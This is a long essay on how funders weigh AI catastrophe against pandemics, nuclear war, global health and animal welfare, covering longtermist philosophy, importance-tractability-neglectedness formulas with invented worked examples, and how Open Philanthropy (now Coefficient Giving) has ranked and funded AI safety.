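Many people think we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. One family of such views, which philosophers call person-affecting, holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for those who die in it, but people who never exist don't miss anything. On these views, preventing extinction is worth roughly what it is worth to people alive today, and the trillions in the table don't count.

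Greaves and MacAskill accept that extinction may then lose its special importance, but they think the objection fails for AI. In many takeover scenarios, the AI spreads through space and creates a vast population of other AI systems, which may be conscious. A tyrant who used AI to gain permanent power might also want many human subjects. In either case, many beings would exist, and work done now could affect how well they live, which one can care about without thinking it good to create people.

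Some writers compare the duty to protect future generations from existential risk with the duty to act on climate change. Most of the expected harm from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and climate policy will change who those people are, because it affects when their parents meet and have children. Few would say that this removes the duty to act. The comparison supports a duty to make future people's lives better, but not a duty to ensure that future people exist. On a person-affecting view, if an AI killed everyone and the AIs that came after it felt nothing, the result would be much like extinction by a virus.

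Some philosophers hold that the future will contain more suffering than happiness. If they are right, preventing extinction would do harm, but improving a future that AI controls would still do good.

### Whether our influence lasts

The effects of most human actions fade. Suppose that in every century there is a 10 per cent chance that some unrelated event cancels the difference an action has made. Only about 35 per cent of the expected effect is left after ten centuries, and 0.003 per cent after a hundred. Over all time, the action is worth only as much as nine centuries of its full effect, by the same formula as in Thorstad's model.

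Christian Tarsney, who wrote the chapter on minimal longtermism with Greaves, has studied how far this undermines longtermism. In one of his scenarios, humanity spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed, so the number of settled planets grows with the cube of time. Thorstad works out a version in which growth starts at once. With a 10 per cent chance of cancellation in each century, his formula gives about 49,000 centuries instead of nine. But Thorstad urges caution, because the world's population is currently forecast to shrink eventually, and a delay before the expansion starts would greatly reduce the figure.

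Greaves and MacAskill look for changes that don't fade by considering persistent states, which the world tends to stay in once it has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. Rule by a superintelligence could be another, because the superintelligence could watch for rebellions and copy itself instead of growing old. Actions that affect which of these states the world enters may matter for as long as the state lasts. This argument is strong for extinction and permanent disempowerment, but much weaker for, say, a law on AI that the next government can repeal.

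### Tiny probabilities

Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly fail, and the thousand people will die. Critics say that anyone who would take the gamble is a fanatic, and that longtermists reason the same way.

A rule that avoids this is surprisingly hard to find. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of bets, each with a very slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a far larger prize. Each step looks like an improvement, yet the steps lead from a sure benefit to a tiny chance of an enormous one. Anyone who refuses that last bet has to refuse some earlier step, and so accept that no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a tiny fall in the odds at that step.

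Greaves and MacAskill also question whether AI work is a gamble of this kind. They put the chance that $1 billion prevents a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. People act on smaller probabilities when they wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, which carries about a one in a million risk of death. A donor who gives $10,000 has only about a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, which seems much closer to such a gamble. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any everyday decision rests on odds that small, and they concede that the worry about fanaticism may hold for individual donors even if it fails for whole societies.

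The objection is stronger against Bostrom's figures, which multiply tiny reductions in risk by numbers too large to picture, than against a safety programme justified by its benefits to people alive today.

### Cluelessness

We may also have no idea whether our actions will make the far future better or worse. A trip to the shops can affect when two people meet, and so which children are born and eventually the course of history. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects can be ignored, because before the trip we have no more reason to expect them to be good than bad.

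That reply is weaker when an action has foreseeable effects in both directions. Suppose $1 billion of AI safety research has a 51 per cent chance of helping and a 49 per cent chance of doing equal harm, perhaps by speeding up dangerous systems. The net benefit falls to 2 per cent of the original. On the cautious estimate of the future, the research still saves two lives per $100, 80 times as many as nets. With a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, it does a twenty-fifth as much good as nets. A funder who can't tell whether the chance of helping is 51 or 49 per cent doesn't know whether to support or oppose the research.

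A funder also can't wait until she understands everything. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have tried to spread Christianity, possibly by violence, and would never have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution. We are probably missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on what they know, and that a funder who doubts her own judgement can pay for research on the question or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. This advice is sensible, but it relies on later funders using the knowledge or the money well. Greaves and MacAskill list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case, along with fanaticism and the estimates of what the money achieves.

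### What would come after us

If a pandemic killed everyone, another civilisation might take our place. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually. It gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth ever did. There is little evidence for these figures, but if either outcome is likely, extinction by disease loses less value than Bostrom's calculation implies.

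An AI takeover could prevent both. It might also leave AI successors that lived well, suffered in very large numbers, or felt nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a good human future is worth 100 and an empty universe 0. If the successors' future would be worth half as much as ours, preventing a takeover gains 50. If they would feel nothing, it gains 100, and if they would create suffering worth −50, it gains 150. If a pandemic would cause human extinction but leave an even chance of an equally good civilisation arising later, preventing that extinction gains 50.

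Reducing AI risk by one percentage point may therefore be worth more or less than reducing pandemic risk by the same amount, depending on what the AI is like and who would otherwise have inherited the planet. Forethought points out that machines whose existence has no value could do harm on a cosmic scale if they took resources that aliens would have used well. These considerations don't make the deaths any less bad for the people the AI kills. They matter only for the part of the ranking that depends on the far future, where they can change the order of two risks even when everyone agrees about their probabilities.

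### Surviving or flourishing

If futures with AI can differ so much in value, improving the future may be more important than making sure humanity reaches it. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) defends a cautious version of this idea. He and the economist Philip Trammell multiply two quantities, Surviving (*S*) and Flourishing (*F*). *S* is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. *F* is how good the future will be on average if we avoid one, as a share of the best future people could realistically achieve.

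MacAskill suggests that *S* is about 80 per cent and *F* about 10 per cent, which makes the expected value 8 per cent of the best possible. Eliminating existential risk this century would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

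The ratio depends heavily on both guesses. Forethought gets 1.9 if *S* is 65 per cent and *F* is 50 per cent, and 9,801 if they are 99 per cent and 1 per cent. The best future is defined as one so good that the forecaster gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance to anything better, which lowers *F*. A wonderful world that lasted for millions of years could still score close to zero if a few imaginable futures were vastly larger.

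Forethought adds that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and an *F* of 1 per cent. If someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run. The future saved is then worth on average only 1.9 per cent of the best possible future, rather than the 10 per cent average across both kinds of world. AI may be an exception, because if very capable AI turns out to need little computing power, a takeover would be more likely but civilisation could also achieve more with the same resources.

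MacAskill names some promising places to start, such as giving advanced AI good values and keeping power from concentrating in a few hands. But he thinks the strongest objection to his view is that *F* may be harder to improve than *S*. A company can stockpile masks or pay for safety research by itself, but protecting the rights of digital minds or sharing out space fairly would take laws and probably international agreements. People also want to avoid dying, while few want to make sacrifices so that distant galaxies are used well. And if superintelligence arrives within a few years, new fields of research may not produce anything in time. For these reasons, MacAskill claims only that improving *F* and improving *S* are of roughly similar priority.

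Another question is what counts as better. MacAskill wants society to reach a state he calls viatopia, rather than a utopia. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can thrive and people make big decisions carefully, so that they can find their own way to a good future. This aim seems wise, but it makes progress on *F* harder to measure than progress on survival.

Thorstad's problem also applies to this comparison. Improvements to the future last only as long as the future does, so a high constant risk makes them less valuable too. Some of the most urgent work also belongs on both sides of the comparison. Forethought lists AI-assisted coups as a neglected threat to flourishing, but a regime that such a coup made permanent could also be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. A funder doesn't need to decide between the two classifications to pay for work that prevents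 such a coup.

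## Comparing causes by what an extra dollar achieves

Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes try to prevent its physical causes. A donor who funds them might still achieve little, because many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve. Vaccinating children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pay for so much of it that a new donor may not find much left to fund. Both examples come from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Similarly, AI could be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe and still be the wrong place for the next dollar, if money can do little about it or others have already funded the best work.

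### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

According to *ITN framework*, a reference entry for effective altruists, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, developed these three criteria around 2013. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt turned them into a formula in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it, calling importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". *Against neglectedness*, an essay that criticises the result, writes the three factors as ratios:

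- **Scale** is the amount of good people do (*G*) divided by the percentage of the problem they solve (*P*).
- **Solvability** is *P* divided by the percentage by which resources grow (*I*).
- **Neglectedness** is *I* divided by the number of dollars added (*D*).

Multiplying the three ratios gives *G*/*P* × *P*/*I* × *I*/*D*. *P* and *I* cancel, leaving *G*/*D*, the good that each added dollar does, which is what a funder wants to know. The formula is therefore true by definition, so an answer can be wrong only if an input is wrong.

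Analysts estimate solvability by asking what share of the problem would disappear if the world doubled its spending on it. 80,000 Hours suggests 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy and about 1 per cent where it is slow. Working out the effect of a single extra dollar from this share requires an assumption about how returns diminish. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, so that every doubling solves about the same share. If going from $1 billion to $2 billion removes 2 per cent of a risk, the next 2 per cent costs another $2 billion, and the 2 per cent after that costs $4 billion.

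Call the risk *r*, current spending *S*, and the share of the risk that a doubling removes *t*. An extra dollar then reduces the risk by

*r* × *t* / (*S* × ln 2),

where ln 2 is about 0.69. It appears because the first dollars of a doubling do more than the last ones. Averaged over the whole doubling, a dollar achieves *r* × *t* / *S*, and the first dollar achieves about 44 per cent more than that.

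The table applies the formula to two causes with invented inputs.

| | AI | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe (*r*) | 10% | 3% |
| Share removed by doubling spending (*t*) | 2% | 5% |
| Current spending (*S*) | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Risk removed by an extra $1 million | 2.9 in a million | 1.1 in a million |

If the AI risk is 10 per cent, an extra million dollars spent on AI removes about 2.7 times as much risk as the same sum spent on pandemics. If the AI risk is 3 per cent, an extra million spent on AI lowers that risk by 0.9 in a million, and spending on pandemics removes 1.25 times as much. The two causes tie at an AI risk of 3.75 per cent. Published estimates fall on both sides of that figure. Ord gave 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, and the tournament's AI experts gave 3 per cent for extinction.

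80,000 Hours scores each of the three factors on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten, so that people can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. It calls a gap of three points or less a close call, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of 100. AI's lead of 2.7 to 1 over pandemics in this example is less than one point, which is far too small to rely on.

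### What each field spends

Spending on AI safety (*S*) has been rising fast. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of grantmakers, lists grants that add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of each total comes from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Some money is counted twice because some funders give to others, and many of the entries are guesses. The totals also leave out what AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves.

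The biosecurity figure counts something quite different. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report that the US government expected to spend almost $13 billion that year on programmes related to health security. This figure covers only one country, predates COVID-19, and includes much spending that had little to do with diseases that could kill everyone. The next table keeps the invented risks and values of *t* and changes only the spending.

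| AI safety spending | Pandemic spending | Which leads |
|---|---|---|
| $550 million (grantmakers, 2025) | $13 billion (US health security, 2017) | AI, by 32 to 1 |
| $1.8 billion (grantmakers, expected in 2026) | $13 billion | AI, by 10 to 1 |
| $1.8 billion | $650 million (a twentieth of the US figure) | Pandemics, by 2 to 1 |

AI's lead shrinks by more than two-thirds from the first row to the second, although AI is no less dangerous. In the third row, pandemics rank above AI because the analyst counts only a twentieth of the federal money as addressing the worst pandemics. Pandemics rank higher whenever she counts less than about a tenth of it.

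80,000 Hours handles this by counting only the money aimed directly at a problem and lowering *t* to allow for everyone else's work. Suppose the world spends $10 billion in ways that reduce pandemic risk, only $1 billion of it on purpose, and doubling the whole $10 billion would remove 5 per cent of the risk. Doubling the deliberate part would raise the total by a tenth and remove about 0.7 per cent of the risk. An analyst can use $10 billion with 5 per cent or $1 billion with 0.7 per cent, but using $1 billion with 5 per cent makes the cause look many times better than it is.

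Spending on nuclear risk is even harder to measure, because it isn't obvious whether to count diplomats, early-warning satellites or the weapons that governments say deter a war. A funder can instead ask how small the nuclear field would have to be for an extra dollar to achieve as much there as in AI safety, where spending is $1.8 billion a year. Suppose that doubling the spending on either risk would remove the same share of it. On Ord's estimates, which put the risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war, an extra dollar then achieves more in nuclear work only if spending there is below $18 million a year. The tournament's extinction estimates for AI and nuclear war are much closer together, which raises the threshold to about $350 million for superforecasters and $330 million for specialists. The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from the field strengthened the case for nuclear work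 on any of these estimates.

### Which input decides the ranking

Making any of the three inputs ten times better makes the cause ten times better, so the ranking depends most on whichever input is least certain. Ord's figure for AI risk is 26 times the superforecasters'. Estimates of spending can differ by a factor of 20, as the pandemic figures do, but a funder can narrow that range with some accounting. Nobody can look up *t*, which 80,000 Hours rates on a scale from 0.01 to 100 per cent, and there is hardly any evidence on where AI falls on that scale.

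Past growth in spending gives a rough check on *t*. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. Growth from there to $1.8 billion is between seven and eight doublings. If each doubling removed 2 per cent of the risk, together they would remove about 14 per cent. A reader who doubts that the field is achieving this much has reason to use a lower *t*, though most of the money is very recent and returns may not follow one curve over a 200-fold increase. Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion would remove 1 per cent of the AI risk implies a *t* of about 1.6 per cent at the 2026 level of spending.

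The value of *t* matters even more when the alternative is malaria nets. If the whole 10 per cent risk were extinction, AI safety would cost about $42 per expected life saved under the invented inputs, compared with $5,500 for nets. The two would be equally cost-effective if a doubling removed only 0.015 per cent of the AI risk. That threshold is very low, but it is hard to say what experiment would show that the field had passed it.

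*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The criticism is somewhat persuasive where a field is small because nobody knows what to do, or where a researcher needs colleagues, data and tools that only a larger field can provide. In those cases, the first dollars may achieve less than later ones. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at a very small scale, but it thinks diminishing returns are the norm. AI safety, at $1.8 billion, is probably too large for that exception to apply.

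### A full estimate for biosecurity

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a whole programme that would bring every country's health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. Using World Bank figures, they put its cost at about $250 billion. The World Bank expected such systems to prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the systems would remove only 1 per cent of the extinction risk, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design the disease to defeat ordinary medicine.

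They had no good way to estimate the risk itself, so they tried three rough ones. The first was the 2008 survey of the Oxford conference. The second started from the chance that research on dangerous flu strains causes a pandemic, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in an existential catastrophe, a figure they called somewhat arbitrary. The third extended power laws for deaths from terrorism and war. To value survival, they assumed that without a catastrophe the population would be 10 billion for another 1.6 million years.

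| Basis of the risk estimate | Risk per century | Cost per year of life | Cost if benefits are discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05–2% | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Flu research | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Power laws | 0.005–0.014% | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Rich countries usually consider a year of healthy life worth buying at up to $100,000. If the far future is included, the programme meets that threshold under every estimate of the risk. With discounting, it meets the threshold only under the survey's estimate, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe as likely to be highly subjective and unreliable. Even under the least favourable estimates, the programme is usually a better use of money than preventing small attacks, which on their assumptions costs $250,000 to $250 million per year of life.

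Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* discusses this paper in a series about inflated estimates. His result on lasting risk, described earlier, shows how much the 1.6 million years matter. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk in every century, surviving this one is worth about five centuries of life, and each cost in the third column is multiplied by roughly 2,000. The survey's range becomes $250 to $10,000, which is still good value, and the range for flu research becomes $62,000 to $3.2 million.

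A fair ranking compares the best available grant in each field, so biosecurity should not be judged a poor cause because this programme does worse than the best AI safety grants. Removing 1 per cent of the risk for $250 billion is over 600 times less cost-effective than the invented example of removing 5 per cent for $2 billion. But clinics and laboratories also do a great deal of good unrelated to extinction, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie think far cheaper ways of reducing the extreme risk probably exist. They point out that the office supporting the treaty against biological weapons had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of around $77 million.

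### Comparing AI safety with nets and hens

A funder who is also considering global health or animal welfare needs a common unit to compare years of human life, higher incomes and less suffering among chickens. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model for this and in May 2026 opened a fund that follows its recommendations. The model compares grantmaking funds, including GiveWell's, two that work on AI and nuclear weapons, one on biosecurity and several on farmed animals.

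For each fund, researchers simulate a range of possible results per dollar over six periods, from the next few years to more than 500 years ahead. They then define several worldviews, each of which specifies how much an animal's suffering counts, how far to trust predictions about the distant future and how to treat risk. The model scores every fund under every worldview and allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives money. The researchers combine the worldviews into one allocation using several methods of compromise, some of which resemble bargaining between delegates.

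Two invented grants show how a funder's attitude to risk can affect her choice. A million dollars of bed nets saves 180 lives for certain. A million dollars of AI safety work has a 1 per cent chance of saving 50,000 lives and a 0.5 per cent chance of backfiring and causing 20,000 deaths, so it saves 400 lives on average. A funder who cares only about the average chooses AI. If she distrusts extreme successes enough to ignore the best 2.5 per cent of outcomes, only the AI grant's chance of harm remains. If she instead gives harm three times the weight, the AI grant scores 200, close to the 180 for nets. One of Rethink Priorities' risk profiles reduces the weight of the top 2.5 per cent without ignoring it. Its *Methodology* page calls that threshold a judgement call and says a different one would have changed the results.

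Risk aversion can therefore be a reason to spend more on preventing extinction, if someone most wants to avoid the worst possible world, or less, if they most want to avoid wasting money. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* reports a similar split over insects. One kind of risk aversion favours helping them, while two other kinds count against it because insects may not feel anything.

Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes animal welfare's relatively large share of the budget to the very large number of animals, the low cost of some of the work, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophes. It says that beliefs about risk, the moral importance of animals and our ignorance of long-term effects matter at least as much as the cost-effectiveness estimates. Small changes in how the model divides extinction risk between AI, biology and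 nuclear war also move significant parts of the budget.

A commenter on the launch announcement objected that half the research team had been animal advocates and none had a special interest in global health. The head of Rethink Priorities disputed this description of his staff, but agreed that no group in effective altruism is unbiased on such questions, and said this was why the organisation publishes its assumptions. Critics can then change an input and see how the results change, but they can't learn from this which moral weights are right. Rethink Priorities also warned that the first version of the model, from 2023, was inadequate for definitive comparisons. The model is most useful for finding out which of your beliefs your preferred cause depends on.

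### Counting one advantage twice

People often score the three factors separately, which can count the same advantage more than once. Suppose that in each of two fields, doubling spending would remove 2 per cent of the problem. One field spends $100 million a year and the other $1 billion, so an extra dollar does ten times as much good in the smaller field. An analyst might judge tractability by asking what another $100 million would achieve. It would double spending in the small field and remove 2 per cent of the problem, but would remove only about 0.3 per cent in the large one. If she then also divides by current spending, the small field appears about 70 times better instead of ten.

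Defining a cause's boundaries carelessly has a similar effect. An analyst who counts every catastrophe involving AI as part of the risk, but counts only grants for technical research as spending, makes AI look more neglected than it is. Narrow causes also tend to rank above broad ones. "Malaria" looks better than "global health" because malaria is one of the most promising parts of global health. Comparing "AI misuse" with "pandemics" therefore partly means comparing a selected part of one cause with the average of another.

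### Why the top-ranked cause tends to disappoint

An analyst who picks the cause with the highest estimate tends to pick one she has overestimated. Suppose three causes all do zero good, and she estimates each with a typical error of one unit, as likely to be too high as too low. Her estimates are right on average, but the highest of the three will average 0.85, as *Optimizer's curse* explains. The highest would average about 1.5 with ten causes and about 2.5 with a hundred. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* applies this to anyone who estimates several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. A former GiveWell analyst argues on Coverage Critic that the overstatement grows rapidly with uncertainty and also affects informal judgements.

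The usual correction moves each estimate towards the value for a typical cause, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. It multiplies the estimate's distance from the typical value by *V*/(*V* + *E*), where *V* is the variance of the true values between causes and *E* is the variance of the error. In the table, a typical cause does 10 units of good per dollar.

| | Estimate | Typical error | Corrected, if true values usually vary by 5 | Corrected, if they vary by 20 |
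|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 15 | 2 | 14.3 | 15.0 |
| AI safety | 25 | 15 | 11.5 | 19.6 |

If causes differ little in what an extra dollar achieves, the AI estimate keeps only a tenth of its advantage over a typical cause and falls behind nets, but if they differ a lot, AI stays ahead. When some estimates have larger errors than others, people can predictably choose the worse option. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* fears that comparisons between AI safety research and better-understood kinds of charity have this problem.

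The answer depends on how much causes really differ. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a correction that is less sensitive to assumptions about this variation, for people who run many experiments and can learn from past results how far outcomes usually vary. A funder of existential risk reduction has no such results, so she should at least try both columns.

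### Safety work that speeds up AI

Some work intended to make AI safer also makes it more useful. A technique that gets a system to follow instructions reliably helps its developer sell it and use the income to build a more powerful system. A grant to train safety researchers may produce engineers who later build faster systems. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Schmidt Sciences pays for safety research, while its broader AI programme focuses more on advancing what AI can do.

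The *t* in the formula should therefore be a net figure. In the invented example, AI falls behind pandemics if *t* drops from 2 to below 0.75 per cent, which happens if faster progress adds back more than 1.25 per cent of the risk. If it adds back more than 2 per cent, a larger budget increases the risk, and the neglectedness of the field is no longer an argument for funding it. A funder has to judge this discount separately for each grant, because a test for dangerous abilities and a method that makes products more capable will have very different side effects.

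### Past averages and the next dollar

A charity's record shows what its average dollar achieved, but an extra dollar usually achieves less. AI safety funding has grown 200-fold since 2017. If returns are logarithmic, the average dollar in a field that has grown that much achieves about five times as much as the next dollar.

In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, a staff member explained how its researchers estimated the number of hens an extra dollar would help in 2026 if it went to a campaign against cages. The best figures they had were averages for past spending, so they cut an estimate based on 2015 to 2024 by 70 per cent, a discount she called a rough guess. They combined the result with another group's estimate for 2025, which they didn't cut. A reader suggested that the 2025 estimate needed a discount too, since it was also an average. For AI safety, even the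 average return is a guess, but a funder can still ask a grantee what it would do with 10 per cent more money, and judge that plan instead of the grantee's best past work.

### When to spend

Two risks can be the same size but best funded at different times. Suppose AI and pandemics each carry a 3 per cent risk by 2100, but all the AI risk comes from one transition within the next ten years, while the pandemic risk is spread evenly over 75. If a funder waits ten years, all the AI risk will have passed, but only 13 per cent of the pandemic risk. Meanwhile her money, invested at 5 per cent a year, will have grown by 63 per cent. If nothing else changes, it will then reduce pandemic risk by about 40 per cent more than if she had spent it at the start, but it can no longer reduce the AI risk, so she should fund AI first.

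The chance of an earlier catastrophe also reduces the value of work on later ones. Rethink Priorities' model, in the version launched in May 2026, lowers the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI by 10 per cent under a worldview that gives a near-term AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance. That discount is too small to change most rankings. The timing of the transition to advanced AI matters much more, but estimates of it rely on forecasts about AI, which have often been wrong. If the transition is 40 years away, some of today's research may be obsolete by then, and the funder may do better to save its money.

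What an extra dollar achieves also depends on other funders' plans. If AI safety spending is about to triple again, a dollar buys more now than it will later. Rethink Priorities advises donors concerned about AI safety to give more now, but also sees a case for saving a decent proportion. Advanced AI might create new things worth funding and bring very large investment returns. However, savings could be lost in a crash or confiscated, or the donor might lose interest.

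### When to spread money over several causes

A donor with $10,000 can't noticeably change the returns in a field that spends $1 billion. If she cares only about the expected reduction in risk, she should give it all to the cause with the highest marginal return, even when the lead is small.

A large foundation would spend enough to eliminate that lead. In the first invented example, an extra dollar achieves more on AI than on pandemics until AI spending reaches about $2.67 billion. A foundation with $2 billion should therefore give the first $1.67 billion to AI and split the remaining $330 million between the causes 4 to 3, in proportion to their values of *r* × *t*. If the true AI risk is 3 per cent, most of the money goes to pandemics under the same rule.

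Rethink Priorities argues that putting everything into one cause requires extremely high confidence. That standard is too strict for a small donor with a single clear goal. She only needs the cause to have a higher expected value than the alternatives, and expected value already accounts for doubt about the estimates. The argument is stronger when the doubt is about values. Someone torn between saving people alive today and protecting future generations may have no common unit for averaging the two aims, and splitting the money between them is a reasonable compromise.

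People choosing careers have a further reason to spread out across problems, because they differ in what they are good at. 80,000 Hours advises groups that coordinate to first work out the best division of people between problems, and then ask who is comparatively good at what. It says the top performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. An excellent virologist who would make a mediocre AI researcher should probably stay in biology, even if the average person would do 2.7 times as much good working on AI.

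## How funders, advisers and governments have ranked AI risk

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) provides more than half of the grant money for AI safety. It made AI risk a major priority in 2016, five years before Carlsmith wrote his six-premise estimate for the organization, so the decision was not based on that estimate.

### The decision of 2016

Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, set out its case for working on AI risk in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He judged the cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and his main estimate was a probability of at least 10 per cent that it would arrive within 20 years. He was moderately confident in that estimate and highly confident that the probability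 was at least 1 per cent.

He described the danger itself in words rather than numbers. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, because people would take precautions, but might be likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He added that he might change his mind within a year.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had assumed that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that any early research would be useless. The 20-year estimate weakened that argument, and researchers persuaded him that some technical problems were already worth working on, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward signal. Open Philanthropy therefore committed heavily to AI that year, mostly in senior staff time, because it wasn't sure it would find large grants to make.

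In making the decision, Open Philanthropy deliberately used the three criteria to organise its argument and didn't multiply them together. Karnofsky explains in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) that the organisation designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers.

### Dividing money between worldviews

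*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses an example about chickens to explain why Open Philanthropy decided not to divide its whole budget by marginal returns alone. Karnofsky estimated that campaigns against cages spared 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that is 25 per cent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Saving a year of human life with malaria nets cost about $100 by the estimates of the time. The campaigns are therefore 10,000 times as good as nets if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, but worthless if hens don't matter, and more research on cages won't settle how much hens matter.

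He called each such bundle of beliefs about facts, values and method a worldview, and proposed giving substantial money to every one that seemed highly plausible. One argument for this relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that giving ten times as much to a cause like AI risk would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder can choose between ten worldviews, and an equal share of her money does 5 units of good under the best and 1 unit under each of the others. Spreading the money evenly does 14 units of good, while giving it all to the best worldview does 10. With these returns, giving everything to the best worldview would do more good only if it were more than nine times as good as each of the others.

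Greaves and MacAskill's cautious calculation put AI safety 4,000 times ahead of bed nets, so a funder who believed it should stop buying nets. Karnofsky accepts that his argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. He doubts that any of them is, because he distrusts the expected-value models that produce such ratios, and he tends to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable. That judgement is the main reason the whole budget does not go to longtermist causes.

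In his other main argument, he treats the worldviews as people with different values who negotiate before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money should spend some of it on the others' causes. On his assumptions about diminishing returns, the rich person loses at most half of what she could have achieved by her own standards, while the others gain far more by their own standards.

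In 2018 he suggested dividing the capital into "buckets", one for each worldview. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and a worldview that includes animals. Coefficient generally divides money according to how credible it finds each one. It admits that this won't maximise good by any single standard, and it doesn't claim to have a precise formula. It thinks small donors can sensibly stick to one area. The policy is a reasonable response to disagreement about values, but it would allow giving AI either a fifth of the budget or three-fifths, so someone still has to decide AI's share.

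### How much Coefficient gives to AI

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

Coefficient directed a little over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. About a third went to AI, which was 5.4 times as much as went to biosecurity. If doubling the spending on either risk reduced that risk by the same proportion, Ord's estimates would justify spending three times as much on AI as on engineered pandemics, and the superforecasters' extinction estimates would justify spending 38 times as much. These ratios apply to spending by all funders, of which Coefficient's is only a part, and they are too far apart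 to support a particular split.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, Alexander Berger warned that the funder's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might do better to help found organisations that could absorb more money later. By autumn, AI giving was on track to almost triple that year, with $352 million committed in August alone.

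The head of the AI and biosecurity programmes attributes the increase mainly to expecting transformative AI sooner than before, because of rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using the systems. Coefficient also expects many new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough to use the new money well. The explanation contains no probability of catastrophe. Berger changed his mind for a similar reason. He ran the global health side for years and was initially sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, but people who expected advanced AI soon kept predicting its progress better than he did. Their record is a good reason to trust their forecasts of AI progress, though a weaker reason to trust their views on its danger.

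Coefficient still tries to equalise what the last dollar achieves within each cause, and sometimes between causes. But Berger says many of its best grants far exceeded its funding threshold, and were possible only because staff had found a founder or practically created the organisation. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that an estimate of the average return in AI safety would have done little to identify. The project became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work in the field.

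Grants have also become larger, and approvals faster. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who told Palisade that the chance of human extinction was about 50%. Another grant, of $10 million, went from first conversation to approval in 12 days. Speed makes sense if the dangerous period is close, but it leaves less time to check whether a project would also make AI more powerful.

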